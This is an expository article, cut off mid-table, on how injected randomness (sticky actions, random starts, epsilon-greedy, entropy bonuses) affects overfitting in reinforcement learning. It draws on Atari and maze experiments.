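# Adding randomness to prevent overfitting in reinforcement learning: sticky actions, random starts, epsilon-greedy exploration and entropy bonuses

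## Overfitting in reinforcement learning and the places where randomness can be added

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play board games and video games, to control robots and to tune large language models. An agent overfits when it does well in the situations it trained on but badly in others that differ only slightly. A common remedy is to add randomness during training to the agent's starting state, its actions or the objective it optimises. Researchers disagree about whether this works, partly because "randomness" can mean several different operations and "overfitting" at least two different failures.

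### The basic concepts in one small maze

As an example, an agent moves through a four-by-four maze with walls between some of the cells. It starts in the bottom-left cell, and the goal is in the top-right cell. At each time step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of the current situation, which here consists of the wall layout and the positions of the goal and the agent. It then takes one of four *actions* (up, down, left or right). If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. After each action it receives a *reward*, which is 1 if the move reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run from the start until the agent reaches the goal or the time limit.

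The agent's task is to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a route of six moves has a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a two-move detour lowers it to 0.9⁷, or 0.48. Discounting therefore favours short routes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step.

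The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. On the shortest route through the maze, the cell next to the goal has value 1, the cell before it 0.9, and so on back to 0.59 at the start. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest Q-value without further planning.

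The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p), where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of possible actions, R is the reward function, T(s′|s, a) is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, and p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In the plain maze, T is deterministic because "up" from an open cell always leads to the cell above. Adding a ghost that wanders unpredictably makes T random.

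A table with one row per state works for sixteen cells, but a game screen can show too many different images to list this way. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network to represent the policy, the value function or both. The network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which allows the agent to act sensibly in states it has never encountered. The network can also store a lot of detail about the states it was trained on.

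### Levels, test sets and the generalisation gap

Suppose now that a program draws the mazes. It lays out the walls and goal from a number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same layout. Each seed yields one *level*, a variant of the environment that stays fixed during an episode. Kirk and colleagues treat a collection of levels as a contextual MDP. A context, here the seed, is set at the start of the episode, stays the same until the end, and may affect the starting state, the rewards, the transitions and the agent's observations.

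When an environment has levels, "generalising" can mean two things, which Murphy distinguishes. An agent may generalise across the states of one MDP, for instance by acting well in a cell of a familiar maze that it has never entered. Or it may generalise across MDPs, for instance by acting well in a maze it has never seen. Most of the dispute about randomness concerns generalisation across MDPs, though much of the evidence for randomness initially concerned generalisation across states.

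To measure the second, an experimenter draws one set of seeds for training and keeps other seeds from the same generator for testing. The *generalisation gap* is then

gap(π) = average return on the training levels − average return on unseen levels.

An agent that averages 0.55 on its training mazes and 0.20 on new ones has a gap of 0.35 between its training and test scores. The gap can be small even when an agent does badly on new mazes. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on both sets. A method can also narrow the gap just by lowering the training score. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the test score as the main measure and reporting the gap beside it.

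For years hardly anyone could observe this gap, because the usual experiments tested agents on their training levels, which makes the gap zero by definition, however narrow the policy. This practice came from the classical problem of finding the best policy for one given MDP, with the agent learning as it acts. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) notes that this formal setup has no separate training and testing stages. That is reasonable if the purpose is to run one particular machine, because only performance on that machine matters. But researchers used the same protocol for benchmarks that were meant to represent general ability.

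*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a benchmark of Atari games, proposed a different kind of split, in which researchers tune their methods on a few games and report results on others. This guards against algorithms whose settings suit only the games they were tuned on, but it doesn't prevent a policy from fitting only the one version of a game it has played.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) suggests that deep reinforcement learning made so little use of regularisers because it lacked a separate test set. A *regulariser* is any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data, so its benefit isn't visible without such data to test on. The paper introduced CoinRun, a benchmark with separate test levels.

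### Sequence memorisation and level memorisation

Suppose an agent trains on a single maze, always starting from the bottom-left cell, and the moves *up, up, right, right, up, right* lead to the goal. The agent earns the same reward whether it reads the maze or has memorised those moves. Learning a fixed list of actions that works without looking at the state is called *sequence memorisation*. Engineers call such behaviour open-loop, because the agent's observations don't affect its actions. Atari games, which are deterministic in their usual emulator, became the classic test for it.

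If the environment errs once, repeating "up" on the third step instead of executing "right", the agent still follows the rest of the list. Provided no inner wall is in the way, it reaches the top row two moves early, moves right, bumps into the upper wall, moves right again and stops one cell short of the goal. A policy that uses the agent's position would move right once more and reach the goal.

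*Level memorisation* is harder to detect. If an agent trains on 200 mazes with different routes, no single list of actions will solve them all, so it has to use what it observes. But it may do so in a way that doesn't help in other mazes. For example, the network might learn to identify maze 17 by a stub of wall in the lower corner, and then learn the correct move for every cell of that maze. This agent recovers when pushed off its route, because it has learned a response for the cell where it lands. However, the responses it learns are specific to the training levels and do not carry over to new ones.

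A random slip defeats the stored list almost by definition. The same argument does not apply to level memorisation, because every state the agent can slip into still belongs to the same training level, and a network with enough capacity can store responses for those states too. Only experiments can show whether the network does this or whether the extra variety pushes it towards a rule that also works in new mazes.

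In either case, noise does raise the agent's *coverage*, the share of the training levels' reachable states that the agent trains on. The six-move route passes through seven of the sixteen cells, and an agent that always follows it learns nothing about the other nine. Slips and varied starting cells take the agent into some of those nine.

### One training step, and where randomness can enter

Most algorithms follow the cycle that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lays out: the agent observes the state, applies an action from some behaviour policy, and then observes the next state and the reward. The learning algorithm uses such records to adjust the network. The probability of a whole run through the maze splits accordingly into separate draws. Leaving out the reward, which may have a random element of its own, Murphy's formula for it is

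p(run) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

The first factor is the starting state, the π factors are the agent's choices and the T factors are the environment's responses. An experimenter can make any of them more random. Randomness can also be added in two places outside the formula, both in the update that follows the run.

| Place in the training step | In the maze | Method that adds randomness there |
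|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent begins in a different cell each time | Random starts |
| Chosen action | The agent picks a move other than its favourite | Epsilon-greedy |
| Executed action | The agent picks "right" and the environment performs "up" | Sticky actions |
| Objective | The update favours policies that spread their probability | Entropy bonus |
| Network | Some units are silent during the computation | Dropout |

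The update depends on the algorithm, and much of the evidence comes from two algorithms. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN, short for deep Q-network, which trains a network to estimate Q(s, a). DQN stores past steps in a memory, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

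Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains the policy directly. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the rest. Its clipped objective removes the incentive for large changes in any one update, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that such changes can still happen.

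### The four methods

**Sticky actions.** With a fixed probability ς, the environment repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, define the executed action Aₜ as

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and aₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where aₜ is the action the agent has just selected. If the agent keeps asking for the same new action, the wait before it takes effect follows a geometric distribution. At ς = 0.25 the action goes through at once 75% of the time, after one step's delay about 19% of the time and after two steps about 5%. The agent may also change its request during the wait, which it could not do under an ordinary random delay. The method bends the Markov property a little, because the next state now depends on the previous action as well as on the present state and choice.

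**Random starts.** Each episode begins from a varied state instead of always the same one:

s₀ ~ p(s₀), in place of s₀ = one fixed state.

If the experimenter controls how the environment is generated, as in a maze, placing the agent in a random free cell is enough. If the simulator allows less control, the experimenter can run a random number of "do nothing" actions before the agent takes over, or start from a point in a recorded human game. After the random start, the environment is as deterministic as before, so Machado and colleagues separate start-state methods from those that disturb the agent throughout the episode.

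**Epsilon-greedy.** The agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and its preferred action otherwise:

aₜ = the action with the highest Q(sₜ, a) with probability 1 − ε, and a uniform draw from all actions with probability ε.

The uniform draw includes the preferred action, so with four actions and ε = 0.1, the preferred action has a probability of 0.925 and each of the others has a probability of 0.025.

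**Entropy bonus.** A term in the training objective rewards the policy for spreading probability over actions. The measure of spread is the entropy

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is 0 for a policy that is certain of its move and log 4, about 1.39, for one that gives four moves equal chances. The algorithm then maximises

expected return + c × average entropy,

with the coefficient c setting the price of certainty. In PPO the bonus is one of three terms, beside the clipped policy objective and the error of the value estimates, and Schulman and colleagues give sufficient exploration as its purpose. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes the aim as a policy that succeeds at the task while acting as randomly as possible.

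Epsilon-greedy and the entropy bonus both make the chosen action less predictable, but they distribute the noise differently. For a single decision, the policy that maximises expected value plus c times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/c), which is known as Boltzmann exploration with temperature c. Murphy compares this rule with epsilon-greedy for two actions, with ε = 0.1 and a temperature of 1. When the actions are worth 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy gives the better one a probability of 0.95 and the Boltzmann rule gives it 0.55. When they are worth 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still gives the better one 0.95, while the Boltzmann rule gives it almost exactly 1. Epsilon-greedy therefore adds the same amount of noise however much the actions differ in value, while an entropy bonus adds more when their values are close and very little when a wrong choice would be much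 worse.

### Three sources of randomness

It also matters where the randomness comes from. *Native randomness* is part of the task, like the wandering ghost or the dice in backgammon. It is present in both training and use, and a good policy has to cope with it. The experimenter or the algorithm adds *injected randomness*, either in a wrapper or in the agent's own policy. A wrapper is a layer of software around the environment that alters what passes between environment and agent. Sticky actions and random starts are normally implemented there, while the entropy bonus acts on the policy. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes a related distinction between methods that modify only the training algorithm and methods that modify the MDP.

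Epsilon-greedy exploration can count as randomness in either the policy or the environment. In DQN, the agent uses it to explore. Cobbe and colleagues instead use it to override a PPO agent's preferred action, and they classify it as randomness in the environment. Their example of randomness in the policy is the entropy bonus.

The difference affects what the agent learns. Suppose the short route through the maze runs beside a pit that ends the episode with no reward. A wrapper replaces the agent's "right" with "down", without the agent observing the change, and the agent falls in. The agent records that "right" led to the pit and lowers its estimate of that action's value. With enough noise, the detour becomes the best route, and an agent that learns to take it has correctly solved the changed MDP.

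If the slip instead comes from DQN's own epsilon-greedy rule, the agent records that "down" led to the pit, which is true and useful. The estimate for "right" need not suffer, because DQN's target assumes the best action at the next step and ignores the exploratory moves the agent will go on making. DQN learns about the greedy policy while following a noisier one, which is called *off-policy* learning. PPO is an intermediate case. It evaluates its policy by the returns of actions sampled from that policy, including random ones, so a policy that stays noisy beside the pit gets lower returns, and training tends to make it more certain there.

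A wrapper also requires design choices that short descriptions of a method rarely mention. In *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) asked whether the environment should overwrite the requested action or insert a random one after it, and whether it should report the interference to the agent. Reporting it complicates the interface, but not reporting it hides information that the agent could have used.

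Experimenters can turn off injected randomness, unlike native randomness, so they can train with it and test without it, or do the reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between using these techniques as regularisers during training, to prevent overfitting, and adding them to the evaluation, to detect it. A method may serve one purpose and fail at the other, so saying that sticky actions "work" is incomplete without saying for which purpose.

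### Regularisers from supervised learning

Supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, has always had separate test data and has its own remedies for overfitting. Injected randomness is usually compared with four of them.

*Weight decay*, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, λ‖θ‖², so that training keeps large weights only where they reduce the original loss enough to offset the penalty. *Dropout* sets each unit's output to zero with some probability during training, which stops the network from depending on any one unit. *Batch normalisation* rescales the values inside a layer by the mean and variance of the current batch of examples and switches to running averages at test time. *Data augmentation* alters the inputs in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. For instance, Cobbe and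 colleagues cover random rectangles of the game image with random colours.

Weight decay is the only one of these regularisers that involves no randomness. Dropout and augmentation make random draws, and with batch normalisation the output for one image depends slightly on which other images are in its batch. These methods differ from sticky actions and random starts in where the randomness enters. They disturb the network or its input, so they change the agent's route through the maze only if they change which action it chooses.

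## The view that randomness stops agents from memorising action sequences

The simplest argument for adding randomness is that it stops agents from relying on a memorised sequence of actions, because a fixed sequence can't adjust to unexpected events. Hausknecht and Stone, and Machado and colleagues, made this argument with experiments on Atari 2600 games. They cared about evaluation as much as training. If a memorised sequence can earn a top score on a benchmark, a high score is poor evidence that an agent makes good decisions.

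### Why emulated Atari games repeat exactly

The Atari 2600 had no hardware source of random numbers. Programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a routine that steps through a scrambled but fixed series of numbers from a starting value. That value had to be written into the game cartridge, so the routine alone would have produced the same series in every session. Hausknecht and Stone explain that programmers avoided this by advancing the register once per frame, 60 times a second, even while the title screen was showing. A human player takes an unpredictable time to start the game, so the register was at an unpredictable point when play began. Other games used the player's own moves as a source of randomness. Pseudo-random numbers control the bat that steals objects in Adventure, for example, and the enemy movements in River Raid.

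A computer agent doesn't pause at the title screen, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which runs the games in an emulator called Stella, starts every episode in the same state. Resetting the emulator can leave different values in its timers, registers and memory, but Machado and colleagues note that the ALE contains code to remove those differences. In almost all games, the same series of actions therefore always produces the same screens and score.

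### The Brute, an algorithm that only memorises

Some of the same researchers had designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit determinism. It treats the entire history of an episode, every action and observation so far, as its state. These histories form a tree in which the root is the start of the game, each action leads down a branch, and a path from the root to a leaf is one complete game. In a deterministic game, the Brute needs to try a branch only once to know where it leads.

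After each episode, the Brute works backwards along the path it has just played and updates the value of each action on it. Machado and colleagues ran it without discounting, so in a deterministic game the value of action a after history h is

q̂(h, a) = r + max_b q̂(h′, b),

where r is the reward that followed and h′ is the longer history that resulted. Untried actions count as −∞. The estimate is thus a lower bound on what perfect play could earn, and it equals a total that the Brute has already reached and can reach again. In the next episode the Brute follows the best path so far, with a few random deviations to look for a better one. The deviations become rarer at nodes it has visited often.

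In a two-move game where *left, left* earned 1 point and *left, right* earned 3, the Brute gives *left* a value of 3 at the root and plays *left, right* until a deviation scores higher. It doesn't compare screens, so what it learns at one node doesn't help it at any other. Machado and colleagues explain that such a narrow search can still work because single actions have little effect in most Atari games, and an agent gains more by pursuing one promising course than by exploring every detail.

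Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning algorithms, DQN and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, on five games, giving each algorithm 50 million frames of play. The second is a linear method that describes the screen by the relative positions of coloured blobs. In the deterministic games, the Brute beat both on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost to both on the other three. They also report that in the 2015 extended abstract of *The Arcade Learning Environment*, which used a different evaluation protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In both comparisons, the Brute was competitive on a benchmark of general ability even though it could not play from any unfamiliar position.

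### A memorising agent under three kinds of noise

The Brute was designed to memorise, but Hausknecht and Stone examined an agent that had come to memorise through ordinary training. They compared two agents produced with NEAT, which evolves neural networks through mutation and selection. The memorising agent evolved on fully deterministic games, and the randomised agent evolved on the same games with epsilon-greedy action selection at ε = 0.005. The randomised agent scored lower when there was no noise but tolerated noise better.

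They considered a kind of noise good if it lowered the memorising agent's scores without lowering the randomised agent's. They tested three kinds on all 61 games that the ALE then supported, and rescaled the scores within each game so that they could pool them.

- **Random initial no-ops.** The game begins with a random number of "do nothing" actions, drawn uniformly from 0 to 499. This changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also hurt the randomised agent considerably, and Hausknecht and Stone judged that it might be too harsh.
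- **Epsilon-greedy actions.** Even ε = 0.005 per frame was enough to derail the memorising agent.
- **Repeated actions.** With probability ε, the environment repeats the agent's last action for an extra frame. This damaged the memorising agent as much as random actions did, and had very little effect on the randomised agent.

Even an ε of 0.005 is enough to disrupt long memorised sequences. The chance that a sequence of 1,000 frames contains no random draws is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A random draw can also happen to select the memorised action, which, with 18 possible actions, raises the chance of an undisturbed run to about 0.9%. A five-minute game of 18,000 frames has 90 random draws on average. Earlier Atari work had used ε = 0.05, and Hausknecht and Stone suggested that researchers could lower it and gain some performance.

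Random no-ops may have done poorly because the randomised agent had trained with random actions but always from the same start, so the no-ops were new to it. Novelty can't explain the good result of repeated actions, which were equally new to the agent but disturbed it less than the random actions it had trained with. This is the strongest evidence for repeated actions, but it comes from one family of agents with a single evaluation per setting, and Hausknecht and Stone present it as box plots without significance tests.

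The experiment is also directly relevant to training. Both agents were evolved with the same method on the same games, and a very small amount of noise during evolution was enough to produce a policy that did not depend on exact repetition. The randomised agent scored lower in the deterministic games, as one would expect if the noise had prevented it from exploiting determinism. Hausknecht and Stone accepted, however, that any randomness forced on a learning agent from outside the environment reduces its performance somewhat.

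### How sticky actions work

Machado and colleagues turned repeated actions into a standard protocol. They wanted the executed action to depend only on the agent's current choice and the previous executed action, so that the environment would stay as close to Markov as possible. They also wanted noise that would not make the games harder for agents that don't rely on determinism, and that would require no changes inside the Stella emulator.

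Sticky actions meet the first and third conditions by construction. At every frame, the environment repeats the previous action with probability ς, called the stickiness, which is recommended to be 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the ALE's current documentation, this was the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any delay in the controls.

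Because the delay follows a geometric distribution, the probability of exactly k repeats before a new action takes effect is

P(k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς).

The mean delay is ς/(1 − ς), which at ς = 0.25 is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds. Machado and colleagues (2017) print the formula for the probability of a k-frame delay with its factors swapped, as (1 − ς)ᵏς. As printed, it would give a mean delay of three frames, nine times too long.

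Atari agents usually use *frame skipping*, in which the agent chooses one action and the environment holds it for several frames, typically four or five. The sticky draw still happens at every frame, but once the new action gets through, it becomes the previous action, so further repeats change nothing. With a frame skip of four, a new action fails to take effect only if the old one repeats on all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or one in 256. Machado and colleagues used a frame skip of five, which reduces this to one in 1,024.

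So the noise almost never prevents the agent's chosen action, but it often delays it. These delays soon disrupt a memorised sequence that depends on exact timing. If the sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Machado and colleagues use the game Q\*bert to show why the form of the delay matters. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life after one wrong hop at the edge. With sticky actions, an agent heading for the edge can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the old action will very probably stop in time. An ordinary random delay rules out this correction and so makes a fall more likely. Uniformly random actions are also dangerous, because any of them might be a hop off the edge.

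### Scores with and without sticky actions

Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game comparison with ς = 0.25. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of training, from 24 runs each for the Brute and Sarsa(λ) and five runs for DQN.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
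| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With the noise added, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix, while DQN lost 11%. The Brute also fell from first place to last on both of the games it had won. In these results, the noise clearly separates agents that memorise from agents that respond to what they observe.

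The sticky scores come from agents that trained with sticky actions from the beginning, so the Brute's collapse is a failure to learn under noise. Hausknecht and Stone tested something closer to running a finished action list in an unfamiliar environment. To cope with random outcomes, the Brute records how often each one follows an action and averages over them. This would work in the two-move game above. If the second move sticks a quarter of the time, *left, right* is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points, and the Brute would still find it. In a full game, the tree of possible histories grows too fast. With a frame skip of five, a change of action can take effect on time, be up to four frames late or fail completely, which makes six possible outcomes. Twenty such changes allow up to 6²⁰ histories, or nearly four quadrillion. The Brute will hardly ever encounter the same long history twice,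 so it usually has no earlier results to use.

It is less certain that sticky actions meet the second design condition, which is to leave other algorithms unharmed. Machado and colleagues concluded that only the Brute suffered substantially, but Sarsa(λ)'s score fell by between 10% and 19% on four of the five games. On Space Invaders it fell by 140 points, more than seven times the standard error implied by the reported spread between runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In their larger benchmark of 60 games, they compared their results with earlier published ones and saw lower scores for DQN and Sarsa(λ) only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

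*Dopamine* (2018) introduced a software framework for such experiments and compared DQN and Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both, although Rainbow seemed to gain from them on Space Invaders. Rainbow still outperformed DQN, so the framework uses sticky actions by default. The lower scores may therefore matter little for ranking algorithms, but scores obtained with sticky actions aren't comparable with those obtained without them.

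### No-op starts and human starts

Varying the starting state interferes less with the agent, which keeps full control of its actions. Researchers used two versions of this on Atari before sticky actions appeared. In the no-op protocol that became standard for DQN, each test episode starts with up to 30 "do nothing" actions. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) added a harder test called *human starts*, in which the agent started from each of 100 moments in a professional player's games, and only the points it scored itself counted.

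The same agent can score very differently under the two protocols. On Asterix, DQN averaged 6,011.7 points with no-op starts but only 124.5 with human starts, which is less than the 164.5 points of an agent that pressed buttons at random. The late starting points can't explain this, since the human reference score fell only from 8,503 to 7,536. Across the 49 games, DQN did worse than the random agent on seven with human starts and on none with no-op starts. Results on some games hardly changed, such as Freeway, where DQN was level with the human player under both protocols.

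The same pattern appears in results from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Their algorithm, Double DQN, corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. They report scores on a scale where 0% is the random agent and 100% is the human player, and give these medians over 49 games:

| Algorithm | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
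| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |
| Double DQN, retuned | not reported | 116.7% |

When tested from human starts instead of no-op starts, DQN kept about half of its median score and Double DQN about three quarters. However, the tests also differed in length, lasting up to five minutes with no-op starts and up to 30 with human starts, and used different human and random reference scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN's solutions do not seem to exploit the determinism of the games.

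Other evidence suggests that DQN's losses were not due to memorised sequences. In the no-op tests of van Hasselt and colleagues, Double DQN also took a random action 5% of the time. Five minutes of play at four frames per decision comes to 4,500 decisions, about 225 of them random, and no fixed list of actions would work with that many interruptions. DQN itself lost very little under sticky actions. More plausibly, DQN used what it observed but had learned good responses only for the kinds of situation that its own play led to. Gorila, a version of DQN by Nair and colleagues with 100 copies of the agent playing in parallel, beat DQN on 31 of 49 games with no-op starts and on 41 with human starts. Nair and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that Gorila generalised better because it had seen many more states.

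Unstable learning may also have contributed. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN themselves, its scores on Asterix and Wizard of Wor fell as its value estimates grew out of control. Both games are among the seven on which DQN did worse than random play from human starts.

Random starts are a weak defence against memorisation because they vary only the opening, and Machado and colleagues note that algorithms like the Brute still perform well with them. Starting with up to 30 no-ops gives at most 31 different openings. Because the Brute's histories include its observations, it can grow a separate subtree for each opening that looks different and memorise a good path through each one. Human starts raise the number of openings to 100, which is still a finite list. Sticky actions, by contrast, keep creating new branches throughout the episode.

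The effect of no-ops also depends on the game. Machado and colleagues say that no-ops make no difference on Freeway, whereas Hausknecht and Stone found that the memorising agent's score changed on every game except Pitfall. The number of no-ops might explain the disagreement, since Hausknecht and Stone allowed up to 499. Human starts have a different problem, which is that someone has to choose the starting points, and the choice affects which scores are possible. For example, an agent can win a full game of Pong by 21 points, but not if it takes over halfway through.

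### Random frame skips and uniform action noise

*Random frame skips* also add randomness throughout the episode. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, introduced this method, in which each action lasts for a random number of frames (two, three or four in the older Gym versions of the Atari games). The agent's choice always takes effect immediately, and only its duration varies. Machado and colleagues regard random frame skips as the closest alternative to sticky actions but list several drawbacks. The method forces every agent to use frame skipping, and the agent can't react to anything that happens while an action is running. It also complicates discounting, because the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of game time.

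*Uniform action noise* replaces the agent's action with a random one at a small, fixed rate. Its main advantage is that it matches epsilon-greedy exploration, which most Atari agents already use. Its drawback is the Q\*bert problem. A random action can be the opposite of what the agent intended, whereas a sticky action always repeats one the agent chose a moment earlier. This may be why repeated actions did so little harm to the randomised agent in Hausknecht and Stone's experiment.

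Machado and colleagues also considered letting the game run in real time while the agent computes its next action, as happens with robots and on some Minecraft and StarCraft platforms. Communication delays would then supply the randomness. But the results would depend on the hardware, and with a fast enough connection the game would become deterministic again.

### What Atari software uses today

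Sticky actions became the official recommendation, and some researchers adopted them quickly. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used a stickiness of 0.25 in all its experiments. The ALE documentation strongly recommends keeping that default and reporting the setting used. The stated aim is to separate research that looks for a single excellent trajectory from research that looks for a policy that copes with disturbances. The first is a legitimate problem in itself and the starting point of the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, but the second is more often the goal of reinforcement learning.

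In practice the defaults have gone back and forth. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE and Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, records in its version history that version 4 of the Atari environments removed sticky actions and version 5 restored them. Both remain available. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page explains that a recent release cut the list of registered environments from 960 to 210 and kept two variants of each game:

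- **v5**, which follows the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, with a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of four
- **NoFrameskip-v4**, which the page calls the most popular, with a stickiness of 0

Much of the software built for speed also sets stickiness to 0 by default. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a fast interface for running many games in parallel, with a default stickiness of 0 and up to 30 no-ops at each reset. EnvPool, another library for parallel environments, also defaults to 0, as does the Atari environment in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. SLM Lab's *Changelog* says that this research library follows v5 and keeps sticky actions on, but that most benchmarks use 0, and it names the popular code collections CleanRL, Stable-Baselines3 and RL Zoo.

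The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the standard wrapper for preparing Atari games, cites the guidelines of Machado and colleagues but begins each episode with up to 30 no-ops, a method their article listed among the weaker alternatives. An experimenter who combines this wrapper with NoFrameskip-v4 trains in a game that is deterministic after the opening, the condition under which the Brute did well.

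Two published scores for "Breakout" may thus come from environments with different amounts of randomness, which sticky actions were meant to standardise. The Farama Foundation warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower an agent's performance, and advises readers to check the settings before comparing training curves.

Hausknecht and Stone suggested two-player games as a long-term alternative, in which the opponent would supply the randomness and no one would have to inject it. The benchmark *STORI* (2025) also puts the randomness into the game, though without an opponent. It modifies Atari games, including Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist, so that experimenters can control several types of randomness separately.

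## The view that neural agents memorise levels in spite of the randomness

Randomness that stops an agent from memorising action sequences may not stop it from memorising levels. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2018, using mazes simple enough to control in every detail. They concluded that neural networks can overfit "robustly", that is, despite the usual forms of added randomness. Later work on procedurally generated games and altered Atari games suggests the same, though less directly.

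### The maze experiments

The agent moves through a grid containing two diamonds, a bomb, a thunderbolt and a key. It gains 1 point for each diamond and loses 1 point each for the bomb and the thunderbolt. The key is worth 0.1 points and ends the episode. The agent loses 0.01 points each time it walks into a wall, and 1 point if it hasn't taken the key after 200 steps. The maximum score is 2.1, for collecting both diamonds and then the key. An agent that moves at random usually runs out of time, so its expected score is negative.

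There were three kinds of maze:

- **Basic:** an empty room of 9×9 cells
- **Blocks:** a 13×13 room with eight single-cell obstacles
- **Tunnel:** a 13×13 room with internal walls that form corridors

A seed fixes the layout, the objects and the starting cell of each level. The network receives the whole maze as a stack of grids, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent.

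Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared network. Like PPO, it trains a policy directly and samples actions from it. Four copies trained the network, while a fifth tracked its test score by playing only held-out levels with the latest version and making no updates. The training sets contained 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. For each setting, they did 20 training runs with varying networks and reported the ones with the best training scores.

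On the basic mazes, agents scored 2.1 in training regardless of how many levels they trained on. Those trained on 10 levels averaged about −0.1 on new ones, a generalisation gap of 2.2 points, while those trained on 10,000 levels also scored 2.1 on new ones. Agents also reached the maximum training score on the harder mazes, but they needed more training levels to do well on new ones. In a few runs with small training sets, the test score fell as training went on, but for many agents it stayed steady. The training score alone therefore didn't show whether an agent had learned to play or had only memorised its levels.

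### Training on random rewards

There was some reason to expect less overfitting in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the networks are usually smaller and even a single level supplies many different states. Zhang and colleagues adapted a test from supervised learning, in which a network trains on random labels, to find out how much these smaller networks could store.

In each training level, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p. The level's seed also determined the flips, so the rewards were the same every time the agent played that level. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1, discarded levels in which every object's reward had become negative, and left the test levels unchanged.

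At p = 0.5, a diamond is equally likely to add or subtract points, and it looks the same either way. An agent can only know which by recognising the level and remembering what its objects were worth. A high training score therefore proves that the agent has memorised levels, and a good test score is impossible by design. The table gives the average scores of the three best agents in the basic mazes.

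| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new levels | Random signs, training | Random signs, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
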